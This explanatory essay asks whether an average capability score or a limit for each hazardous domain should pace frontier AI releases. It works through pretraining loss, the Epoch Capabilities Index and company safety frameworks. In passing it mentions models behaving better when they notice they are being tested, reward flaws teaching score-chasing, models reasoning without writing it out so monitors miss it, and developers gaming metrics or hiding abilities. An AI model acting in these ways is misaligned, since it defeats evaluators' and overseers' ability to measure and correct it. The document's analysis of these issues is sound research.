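# Uneven capability gains: how a small average step can hide a large jump in one hazardous domain

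## Capability steps, post-training and the scores that sum up a model

Companies that build large AI models release a new one every few months, and it can usually do more than the last. In late 2026, senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading developers, published ideas for pacing those gains. One kind of proposal limits how much more capable each model may be than the last tested model. To apply such a limit, a developer or regulator needs to choose a scale for measuring the difference in capability.

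A capability step is the gain in ability from one tested model to the next. A step limit is a rule on how large that step may be before the developer has to run new tests or add safeguards. A danger threshold, by contrast, is a fixed level of ability in one domain at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards, however the model got there. A model can take a large step and stay below every danger threshold, or cross one with a small step.

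The choice of scale matters because a model's abilities can improve at different rates, and an aggregate measure combines them into one number. That number could rise only slightly while the model improves sharply in one hazardous domain, a field such as biology or offensive cyber (breaking into computer systems) in which high ability could enable mass harm.

### Why small steps

Engineers usually improve a technology by learning from its failures, but this may not always be possible in AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Carlsmith (2024), in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, examines the claim that people will have to get alignment right on the first try that counts, with no chance to learn from a failure. He ties that try to the moment, if it ever comes, when AI systems are first able to kill or disempower all humans if they attempt it.

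Carlsmith also gives reasons not to despair. Researchers can still learn from failures short of catastrophe, for instance by catching an AI system trying to take over. People also sometimes get hard technical things right the first time, as with the moon landing, where engineers could first work in lower-stakes settings that were close enough to the real one. He thinks a core part of the worry is that there might be no such settings for AI.

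If each model is only a little more capable than the last, developers can use their experience with one to prepare for the next. Any new problem should be only a little worse than those they have already handled, so people should survive it. It should also resemble earlier problems closely enough for developers to learn from it before the next step. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* similarly argues that progress so far has been more incremental than some people feared, so researchers have been able to iterate.

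But this reasoning only works if the new model is similar to the old one in the ways that could hurt people. Suppose a model is 2% better on average but twice as good at breaking into networks. That is a large step for the people who defend networks, and they would have learned little about it from tests on the previous model.

The proposals are mostly about capability in general. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which Sam Altman and Greg Brockman published in November 2026, argues for limits on how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) becomes relative to people. Its second principle would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, read the whole proposal as a fancy way of having no limits. Whether he is right depends a good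 deal on what the thresholds measure.

### Pretraining and post-training

Developers train a model in two broad stages, and the second is the main reason to suspect that one skill could improve more than the rest.

*Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes pretraining, the first stage of training. The developer starts with a network whose weights (its internal numbers) are random. The network receives a stretch of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable, and repeats this over an enormous body of text. The developer has some influence on the result through the choice of text, for example by including more code, but does not pick skills one at a time. The network can learn anything that helps it predict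 the text.

Post-training is all the training after that, chiefly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a person or a program grades the attempts, and training makes the kind of behavior that earned high grades more likely. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code, and be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. The developer chooses the tasks, which matters for step limits because a company could write ten thousand exercises in finding software flaws and none in chemistry.

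Even so, the skills may not improve independently in practice. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says that pretraining gives the model its knowledge, post-training lets it get at that knowledge, and the harness (the software and tools around the model) lets it apply what it knows. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, goes further in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, arguing that the many techniques in modern AI mostly make use of an intelligence that comes from pretraining. If that is right, narrow post-training draws on general ability from pretraining, and the level of that ability may limit how far a single skill can improve. Whether this limit exists, and how tight it is, has to be tested.

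### Pretraining loss

The first of the two aggregate measures is pretraining loss, also known as log-perplexity or cross-entropy loss. It measures how badly a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen.

Raschka explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Give the model the first three words and look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate". Do the same for each token in the test text, take the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and average the results:

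loss = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token t, given all the tokens before it)

where T is the number of tokens. If the model gave "chocolate" a probability of 0.9, that token adds only 0.11 to the sum. A probability of 0.5 adds 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. A model that predicted every token with certainty would have a loss of zero, so lower is better. Greene does the same sum with logarithms to base 2, which turns the answer into bits. A model that predicts a text well can also store it in fewer bits, which is why people in the field often describe pretraining as learning to compress.

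In November 2026 OpenAI published this figure for its own models and suggested that developers use it as a shared yardstick. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) note in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis from the evaluation group METR, that the data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured all of them on one fixed set of text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. A fall of 0.022 means that the probability the model gives to the correct token rises by about 2% (as a geometric average), and a fall of 0.156 means that it rises by about 17%.

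The number does not depend on reinforcement learning, as Kaplan points out, so two models that share a pretrained base have the same loss no matter how their developer trained them afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks it therefore misses at least half the picture. He adds that the score also changes with the training data and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. That makes it hard to compare models from different companies, though a company can still compare its own successive models.

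### Benchmarks and the Epoch Capabilities Index

The other aggregate measure is based on what finished models can do. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. Cybench, for example, has 40 tasks from professional-level hacking competitions, and a model's score is the share it solves.

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, points out that a bad model and a terrible one both score 0%, and a good model and a superb one both score 100%. The benchmark can only compare models that score in between, and the leading models soon score near the maximum, at which point the benchmark is said to be saturated.

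Epoch's answer is to stitch many benchmarks together. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines results from 41 benchmarks, by Epoch AI's count, into one general score. The method comes from educational testing, where examiners have long needed to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number, its capability. Each benchmark gets two: a difficulty, and a slope that reflects how quickly scores rise as models improve. Epoch AI connects them with this formula:

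expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

When capability equals difficulty, the exponential is 1 and the expected score is 50%. A more capable model should score above that and a less capable one below it. The expected scores plotted against capability form an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle.

Epoch's example is ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles with a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model with a capability of 140 is 5.4 points below the difficulty. Multiplying that gap by the slope gives −1.13, which the formula converts to an expected score of about 24%. (Epoch's table has 25%, presumably because the published slope is rounded.) A model at 145 should score 48%, and a model at 150 should score 72%. On WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark with the same difficulty but a slope of 0.08, going from 140 to 150 raises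 the expected score only from 39% to 59%. Between 170 and 180, the expected ARC-AGI score rises only from 99.4% to 99.9%. Raw percentages are therefore a poor basis for a step limit, because the same capability step can produce a large, moderate or negligible change in score depending on the test.

Epoch estimates the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from benchmark scores alone, choosing the values that best fit all the scores. Two models that never took the same test can be compared if other models took both tests, because those shared results show which test is harder. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to enter the index, because the curve is steep enough in that range to be informative.

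The units are arbitrary, like degrees of temperature, so Epoch defines the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, at 150. The uncertainty Epoch reports for any other model is about its position relative to those two. Epoch finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, or a little over one point a month, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Anthropic keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI.

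Epoch AI concedes that summing up a model in a single number oversimplifies it. Developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks without making it better overall. A score also depends on elicitation, meaning the effort, tools and computing budget that testers use to bring out a model's full ability.

Pretraining loss and capability scores can differ widely on the size of the same step. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the later reasoning model o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those are ECI points, as they appear to be, the gap equals about a year and a half of progress at the recent pace. A step limit based on loss alone would have registered almost no step.

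### Scores for a single domain

A domain-specific ECI applies the same method to one field, such as math or software engineering. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the benchmarks keep the difficulties and slopes from the general fit. Epoch then discards results from outside the field and re-estimates each model's capability, choosing the value that brings predicted scores closest to the actual ones. A model needs results on at least two benchmarks in the field. If a model has a math ECI of 160 and a general ECI of 155, it does as well at math as a typical model with a general ECI of 160, and less well elsewhere.

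The Cyber ECI needs an extra step because the general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks. A leap in hacking skill alone would barely change a model's score on that index. Epoch adds 34 cyber benchmarks, fits the enlarged collection from scratch, and then computes the Cyber ECI in the usual way.

One limitation of these scores is that Epoch anchors every domain's scale to the same two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are therefore 20 points apart in math, in software and in general, even if math improved faster than the rest. Domain scores can show a sudden jump by one model, but not that a whole domain has been improving faster than the others for years.

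Epoch often expresses a jump in months ahead of trend. It fits a straight line to earlier models' scores by release date, finds the date when that line reaches the new model's score, and counts the months from the model's actual release to that date. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, 2026) uses a line starting in early 2025 to assess Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026. It estimates that the model was about 7 months ahead on the Cyber ECI, with a wide 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The conversion to months also depends on the slope of the line. A six-point lead is about five months when the trend rises by 14 points a year, but a full year when it rises by 6.

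People who favor step limits can disagree about which measures to use. Some may think a general measure is enough to judge the size of a capability step, because a model's abilities mostly rise together. Others may think each hazardous domain needs its own limit, because post-training can greatly improve one dangerous skill while barely changing the general score.

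## The view that general measures can size a step

People who favor a general measure point out that evaluators only test for abilities they have thought of, so the next model may have a dangerous ability that no test covers. In the essay that proposed pretraining loss as a shared measure, Pachocki argues that surprising abilities emerge mainly through progress on compression, which for a language model means better prediction. If he is right, a fall in loss is a warning about abilities of every kind, including those with no test yet.

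### Better prediction as a warning

Pachocki cites OpenAI's own record as evidence. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model with a loss of about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities somewhere between 0.70 and 0.68, but he does not know which ones and warns that "we may not be testing for them today".

These numbers are easier to picture as probabilities. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, taking the geometric average. At 0.91 the figure is 40%, at 0.76 it is 47%, and in the window Pachocki is worried about it is roughly 50%. That may look like a small change for so much new ability. But many tokens are easy for any decent model, so a small change in the average can come from a large improvement on the few that are hard. (Pretraining loss is itself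 an average, and can hide uneven progress for the same reason as any other.)

The window is also close. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's report on the two companies' figures, puts an unreleased OpenAI model from November at 0.732. At the recent rate of decline of 0.156 a year, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in about four.

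Loss also has practical advantages, which 机器之心 summarizes. It covers a broad range of abilities in one number and does not saturate as easily as a benchmark. Developers can also measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so a company could learn that it is about to take a large step in time to stop. Tests on the finished model come later, and Pachocki expects them to become less reliable because models are increasingly aware of when someone is testing or training them. Faking a poor prediction of hidden text is presumably harder for a raw pretrained model than behaving well in a test it has recognized.

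He proposes a series of "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. Developers would commit not to cross the first limit until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people or other models read an AI's written reasoning for signs of trouble. After meeting the milestone, developers would set the next limit. He also wants them to agree on how to evaluate models in the new range, and how to attack the safety arguments for them, before anyone first uses such a model.

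This works as a step limit if the limits are close enough together, and it doesn't require anyone to know what the next step will bring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk whose reaction Mowshowitz quotes, observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Someone who accepts Pachocki's argument can agree and still want the limit, since unpredictable abilities are a reason to take smaller steps. Choosing the size of the steps is harder, because a fall of 0.02 in loss might bring very little new ability or a great deal.

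*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), written for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, lists and answers the four weaknesses that Pachocki concedes. The first is that losses are hard to compare between companies. Larsen and his coauthors think a reasonable third party could fix this fairly easily by building a shared dataset.

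The second weakness is that loss is not tied to evaluations a developer can act on, so a security team cannot tell from a lower loss what to defend. The third is that loss leaves out progress made after pretraining. The fourth is that nobody knows how low loss can go. Some of any text is unpredictable even in principle, so loss will stop falling somewhere above zero. Close to that floor, a tiny fall might be a large step.

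Larsen and colleagues treat the second and fourth as questions about when to slow down, and they are not very worried about them because they think developers should slow down now anyway. That answer is reasonable for a pause but less useful for a step limit, which requires some idea of how much new ability a given fall in loss represents.

OpenAI measures loss on its own code, so its published curve directly measures only how well models predict software. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, objected that recent models train more heavily on code, which could exaggerate their progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov computed losses for the base models behind 19 open-weight reasoning models (models whose weights anyone can download) on three collections of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous material. The losses on the three collections correlated strongly,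 and his main results barely depended on which he used. Losses on the individual datasets within those collections also correlated, though not always as strongly. So better prediction of code does seem to go with better prediction of other text, at least in those models. This doesn't establish whether it also goes with, say, better planning of a laboratory procedure.

### How closely benchmark scores move together

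A second argument for general measures is based on how finished models perform. If a model that is good at one kind of task is usually good at the others, one score can stand in for many.

Epoch AI has measured how closely model rankings on different benchmarks agree. For each pair of benchmarks, it ranked the models by their scores on each and calculated the rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The median was 0.79 for two benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for two in different categories. So a model's rank on a math test, for instance, predicts its rank in another field nearly as well as it predicts its rank on a second math test.

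Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* goes further and applies principal component analysis to the data behind Epoch's capabilities index. The analysis treats each model as a point, with one coordinate for each benchmark, and finds the direction in which the points are most spread out. This direction, the first component, amounts to a weighted sum of the benchmark scores. The analysis then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The first component would account for nearly all of the spread if one underlying ability determined every score, and for little of it if models' abilities were unrelated.

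Epoch kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores. It filled in missing scores from the five most similar models, which probably makes the common pattern look a little stronger than it is. The first component captured about half the variance. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, as expected of a general ability, ranging from 0.30 for a graduate-level science test to 0.19 for the hardest tier of a research mathematics test.

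Epoch ran the same analysis on random data of the same shape to test which of the other components were meaningful. The second component was borderline, and the rest were no larger than noise would produce. Models that scored high on the second component tended to be good at agentic tasks (working through many steps with software tools) and bad at vision and advanced math. When the author showed the weights to a colleague, the colleague said "it's Claude". The five models that scored highest on the component were all Anthropic's and the five lowest were all OpenAI's, so it was named "Claudiness".

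The result fits two explanations, which Epoch AI calls "deep" and "contingent". If the deep explanation is right, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, and a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. Under the contingent explanation, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each, but scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and companies pay for the work on every ability.

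Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds, but a step limit would work far better in the deep one. In the contingent world, abilities rise together only as long as developers choose to raise them all, and a company that concentrated on hacking could break the pattern. Epoch's author counts Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not also become exceptional at advanced math.

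Pachocki (2026) also accepts that abilities improve at different rates. In *An Alien Mind*, an essay from September, he writes that current algorithms generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. He believes OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research specifically if it gave that more attention. He also notes that an AI can become very dangerous if it exceeds people at enough things, even if not at everything.

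### Why old and new models inflate the correlation

These correlations overstate how closely abilities are tied, even as a description of the past. The data include models released years apart, and newer models are better at almost everything. Two otherwise unrelated skills will correlate strongly if both have improved over time, just as children's shoe sizes correlate with their vocabularies because both increase with age.

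A made-up example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two skills both improve by 14 points a year, and each model also strays from that trend by about 5 points (one standard deviation) in each skill, independently. The correlation between the skills is then

correlation = variance due to the trend / (variance due to the trend + variance due to straying)

If models are released evenly over three years, the trend spans 42 points and has a variance of 42²/12, or 147. The variance due to straying is 5², or 25. The correlation is then 0.85, which looks like strong evidence of a single general ability. If the models all come from one six-month period, the trend spans only 7 points, its variance is about 4, and the correlation falls to 0.14.

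A step limit applies to models released months apart, so the second figure is closer to what matters. The position is slightly worse than that figure suggests. In this example, learning that a new model gained more than expected in one skill wouldn't help you predict its gain in the other, because the unexpected parts of the gains have zero correlation, even though the skill levels correlate at 0.85.

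A median correlation of 0.68 across models released over several years cannot establish that real skills are more closely related than these, though they surely are. A better test would compare models released at about the same time, or remove the trend first and correlate what is left. Claudiness gives some idea of what such a test might find, since it describes how models differ once the general component is removed.

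Another limitation is that Epoch's analysis could not have found a hacking component even if hacking skill were quite separate from everything else. A group of benchmarks can form its own component only if the data include several of them, and the general index contains almost no cyber tests.

Epoch also did this work around the release of Google's Gemini 3 in late 2025, so it predates the models that now worry people most. If developers have since trained more heavily for particular fields, the general component could have weakened. The clearest sign of change in 2026, though, is that the two general measures have diverged. According to 机器之心, METR found no acceleration in the ECI to match the recent acceleration in OpenAI's loss.

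### Kaplan's reply: similar loss, different ability

Kaplan answered Pachocki on December 4, 2026 by publishing Anthropic's own loss curve. He calls loss an excellent research tool, for example for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he thinks it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

The first is that it leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. 机器之心 gives the figures from his charts, with each model's AECI score:

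| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

(Each company measures loss on its own code, so an OpenAI figure cannot be compared with an Anthropic one.)

Lorica's example was the gap between GPT-4o and o3. GPT-4.5 is a bigger problem for a limit based on loss, because it predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let the more capable o3 through. The three Claude models resemble GPT-4o and o3, with a gain of 10.5 points and no change in loss.

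On Epoch AI's public index, o1 scores 142.67 and o3 scores 147.06. These are close to Anthropic's figures, so the scores do not seem to be peculiar to Anthropic's index.

Even when loss and ability both improve, the gain in ability for a given fall in loss varies. Among the recent models that 机器之心 lists, going from Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 lowered the loss by 0.002 and raised the AECI by 4.7 points. Going from Fable 5.2 to Anthropic's unreleased November model lowered the loss by 0.012 and raised the AECI by 6.9 points. The AECI therefore rose by about 2.4 points per 0.001 fall in loss in the first case and about 0.6 in the second. A developer that limited each new model to a fixed fall in loss would have allowed very different gains in ability.

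This is a serious problem for Pachocki's measure, though he had already conceded the basic point. Mowshowitz drew the same conclusion from OpenAI's loss curve before Kaplan replied. Loss barely changed in the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, so Mowshowitz concludes that almost all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was simply a larger model.

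The capability gains that a limit on loss would miss are easier to estimate for open-weight models. Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its own release date. The formula accounted for 90% of the variance in scores (R² = 0.90). With loss held fixed, the score still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%).

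If the same were true of the leading companies, capping loss would at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, especially once a cap had made post-training the only way to improve. A company that could no longer lower its loss would have a strong reason to look harder for other gains.

Both results are evidence against relying on loss alone, but not against general measures, since the AECI did show the gap between GPT-4o and o3. The comparisons also do not show that one domain rose by itself. The AECI is an average too, and it could rise by 22 points if every skill improved at the same rate. Someone who accepts all of Kaplan's figures can still size a step with a general measure by using the AECI instead of loss.

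### Gaming a limit, and pushing progress elsewhere

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could easily distort loss. According to 机器之心, his examples include changing how the learning rate (the size of the adjustments to the weights) declines near the end of pretraining, or adding other training objectives. Either can make loss look worse without weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for a low loss. To make a model look worse on something like the ECI, a developer would have to either sell a worse product or deliberately misreport the results, which auditors are more likely to catch.

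Larsen and colleagues give a cruder example, a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, a single Z in the test text makes the loss infinite. Auditors would spot this trick at once, but to catch subtler ones they would need to read the training algorithms and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden. They might also struggle to say what counts as cheating, since a company could have honest reasons to change its tokenizer or train on something other than next-token prediction.

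Loss per token can differ between developers' models without anyone acting in bad faith. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers this loss. A naive comparison would make them look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's models. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this was not hard and that they were not making a specific proposal. In the discussion below the post, Zach Stein-Perlman called perplexity very easy to game. Davidmanheim thought it was still harder to game than most of the plausible alternatives, but agreed that a limit on pretraining alone would be insufficient.

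The third drawback is that effort could shift to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could be more dangerous. If companies cannot improve pretraining, he expects them to take smaller, cheaper base models and apply much more reinforcement learning, perhaps even slipping ordinary text prediction into that stage. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a flaw in how one of them gives rewards can teach a model to chase scores or misbehave.

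Kaplan's evidence comes from four recent Claude models that Anthropic post-trained at around the same time. In automated audits, the models with stronger pretraining misbehaved less. The misbehavior score fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. 机器之心 notes that Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware that it was being tested, which may have made it behave better. He also grants that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. That is a large part of why OpenAI wants to limit loss. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors improve as well.

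The third drawback may be the most important for a step limit. A cap on loss would shift effort from the stage that raises skills broadly to the one that can target particular skills, so it might make steps more uneven than they are now.

### What each side would measure instead

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add other measures. 机器之心 lists a general score, such as the ECI, for finished models, internal tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and tracking of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved people remain. Outside evaluators with employee-level access would test the strongest unreleased models. A company would also wait some days before using a new model for research on AI capabilities.

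None of these measures is specific to cyber or biology. Two of them concern particular abilities, doing AI research and escaping monitoring. Kaplan chose them because he wants to avoid recursive self-improvement (AI systems building better AI systems) without human oversight, and for that purpose they matter more than a model's knowledge of viruses. A company could still follow his whole list, take a small step on the ECI, and release a model that was much better at breaking into networks. Kaplan disagrees with Pachocki about which general number to use, but like Pachocki, he doesn't ask for a separate number for each hazardous domain.

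The AI Futures Project judges limiting loss to be "good, but less good than other pacing proposals". Larsen and colleagues assess a simple version, in which companies train no model with a lower loss for at least the next few months. They worry most about what they call overhang, where researchers would keep discovering better training methods without using them. A company that broke the rule, or a thief who stole the methods, could then catch up very quickly, which is the kind of large, sudden step that a step limit should prevent. Larsen and colleagues would be much more in favor of a version that also restricted the buildup of unused methods.

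They also suspect that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build smarter systems despite the cap. They still support the proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance. They expect people to notice the worst gaming and improve the rules, and they think a real standard for pretraining would make it easier to add limits on the rest.

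Most of this debate is about the pace of AI progress as a whole, and a general measure may well be good enough for that. Keeping a step small enough for people to survive is a stricter task, and a general measure is good enough for it only if no hazardous skill moves far from the general score between one model and the next. Suppose the rule allows a rise of 5 points on the ECI. If hacking ability always stays within 1 point of the general score, the step in hacking is at most 7 points (from 1 point below to 1 point above), and a developer can allow for that with a slightly lower limit. If hacking ability can differ from the general score by 10 points, the same rule permits a step of up to 25 points, nearly two years of progress at the recent rate.

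## The view that each hazardous domain needs its own limit

If a limit of 5 points on the general score can let hacking ability rise by 25, the obvious remedy is to score hacking separately and limit that. The same goes for biology and any other hazardous domain. The case for doing this has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Mass harm comes from particular skills, such as breaking into a power grid or designing a virus, and not from a high average.
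2. An average over many skills can hardly move while one of them leaps.
3. Post-training lets a developer cause such a leap, on purpose or by accident.
4. So a limit on the average does not limit the danger.

Developers already accept that harm comes from particular skills, and neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind uses an average to identify them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks a field of capability only if it can identify a causal path from that capability to such harm. Google DeepMind, in its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), starts from the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm and identifies the minimal set of capabilities each would require.

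But an attack usually takes more than one skill. Google DeepMind's assessments also cover agency, tool use, reasoning and scientific understanding, which matter in every domain. OpenAI studies what it calls long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. A model that knows a great deal about software flaws but loses track of its plan after ten minutes could become much more dangerous by getting better at planning, and a quiz on cyber knowledge would not detect the change because the model would have learned nothing new about hacking. The premise is still reasonable if "skill" means the ability to carry out the whole harmful task, but then the tests for each domain have to cover the whole task.

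The claim about post-training is the most open to doubt, and judging it requires evidence about how training works. The case for separate limits depends more on whether leaps are possible than on how often they occur. Even if leaps are rare, a limit on the average could seem adequate for years and then fail when one happens. But separate limits would add little besides paperwork if hazardous skills cannot get far ahead of general ability.

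### How much an average can hide

Suppose the aggregate measure is a plain average of ten domains with equal weight, and the rule is that it may not rise by more than 3 points. A new model gains 1 point in nine domains and 21 points in cyber. The average rises by

(9 × 1 + 21) / 10 = 3

so the model complies.

The same calculation works for any weights. Let w be the weight of cyber in the average, so that the other domains share the remaining 1 − w. If cyber rises by x and the others rise by r, the average rises by wx + (1 − w)r. Setting this equal to the limit L and solving for x gives the largest rise in cyber that the rule permits:

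x = (L − (1 − w)r) / w

With a limit of 3 points, the permitted rise in cyber is:

| Weight of cyber | Others rise by 2 | Others rise by 1 | Others do not rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 10% | 12 | 21 | 30 |
| 5% | 22 | 41 | 60 |
| 1% | 102 | 201 | 300 |

Rearranging the formula makes the pattern clearer:

x = L + ((1 − w) / w) × (L − r)

Cyber can exceed the limit by the amount the other domains fall short of it, multiplied by (1 − w)/w, where w is cyber's weight. At a weight of 10%, the multiplier is 9. In the example, the other domains are 2 points short of the 3-point limit, so cyber can exceed it by 18 points. If the others had risen by the full 3 points, cyber could have risen by only 3 as well.

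So a limit on the average is weakest when general progress is slow, which is also when a company has more reason to look for gains in particular skills. The limit is weaker still if other domains get worse. If the other nine each fall by 1 point, perhaps because training focused on something else, cyber can rise by 39 points without breaching the limit.

A lower limit on the average would help, but it would also stop models that add very little risk. To guarantee that cyber never rises by more than 5 points, even when nothing else improves, the limit would have to be half a point, which would rule out even a model that had improved by just 1 point in every domain.

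If cyber has a weight of zero, no value of L restricts it. The general ECI is close to this case, since Epoch AI built it from a pool with almost no cyber benchmarks. Cyber probably has some indirect weight through the software engineering tests, because better programmers tend to be better hackers. Supporters of general measures rely on this correlation, but a limit is meant to protect people even if the correlation fails. Pretraining loss gives zero weight to everything a model learns in post-training, in every domain.

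The ECI's weights also vary, because it is not a plain average. In the least-squares fit that Epoch AI uses for its domain scores, each benchmark's influence depends on how steeply its expected score rises at the model's level of ability. For small changes, the influence is roughly proportional to the square of that steepness. At a score of 95%, the curve is about a fifth as steep as at 50%, so a nearly saturated benchmark has only about 4% of the influence it had in the middle of its range. Adding a few cyber tests to a general index would therefore give cyber real weight at first, but hardly any once models found those tests easy.

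### One limit for each domain

The alternative is a rule with no average in it. For every domain on a list, the gain since the last tested model must stay within that domain's own limit:

gain in domain i ≤ limit for domain i

If each of the ten domains in the example had a limit of 3 points, the gains in nine would be well within it and the gain in cyber would exceed it by 18 points. The developer would have to run new cyber tests or add safeguards against hacking before going further, but would not have to do anything extra for the other nine. A model that gained 3 points in every domain would have the same average gain as the first model and would be within every limit.

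If the list covers everything in the average, the domain rule is strictly tougher than the general one. Ten gains of at most 3 points cannot average more than 3, but an average of 3 can include a single gain of 21. In practice the list would be much shorter, because nobody needs a safety limit on translation or poetry. Any skill missing from the list would then have no limit, just as cyber has none in an index without cyber tests. Pachocki's worry about abilities that nobody has thought to test applies here too. The natural answer is to keep a general limit as well, as a backstop for dangers that are not on the list.

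The limits can differ between domains. A developer might permit a gain of 10 points in mathematics but only 3 in cyber. A point does not mean the same thing in every domain, so someone has to work out for each one how much more an attacker could do with a model that scored 3 points higher. This is harder than choosing a number for a general index, but the answer is closer to what people want to know.

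A company should also measure the gain from the last model that went through full testing. If it compares each version only with the one before it, tested or not, seven updates of 3 points each add up to 21 points without breaking the rule.

A limit on cyber capabilities could also hold back useful work. OpenAI wants models with strong cyber skills to help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers find them, and delaying a model would delay those fixes. This drawback is smaller than it looks, because a step limit in this sense requires new tests or safeguards but doesn't ban the model. If a model exceeded its cyber limit, the company could give it to defenders first.

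### Which domains have danger thresholds

Large developers already assess hazardous domains one at a time, but what they set for each is a danger threshold, not a step limit.

OpenAI sets two thresholds in each of three fields, a lower one called "High" and an upper one called "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat. It is Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process using laboratory equipment without human help. In cyber, High includes automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-protected targets, and Critical includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. In AI self-improvement, High means being as useful as giving every OpenAI researcher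 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, and Critical means fully automating AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards against a High model's risks before release, and against a Critical model's risks during development too.

This version of the framework dates from April 2025. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that a rewrite was under way.

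Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its framework in April 2026. The framework groups biology and chemistry with nuclear and radiological weapons, and has thresholds for cyber, for harmful manipulation and for AI research. For some risks it adds a lower level, at which Google DeepMind expects significant but not severe harm.

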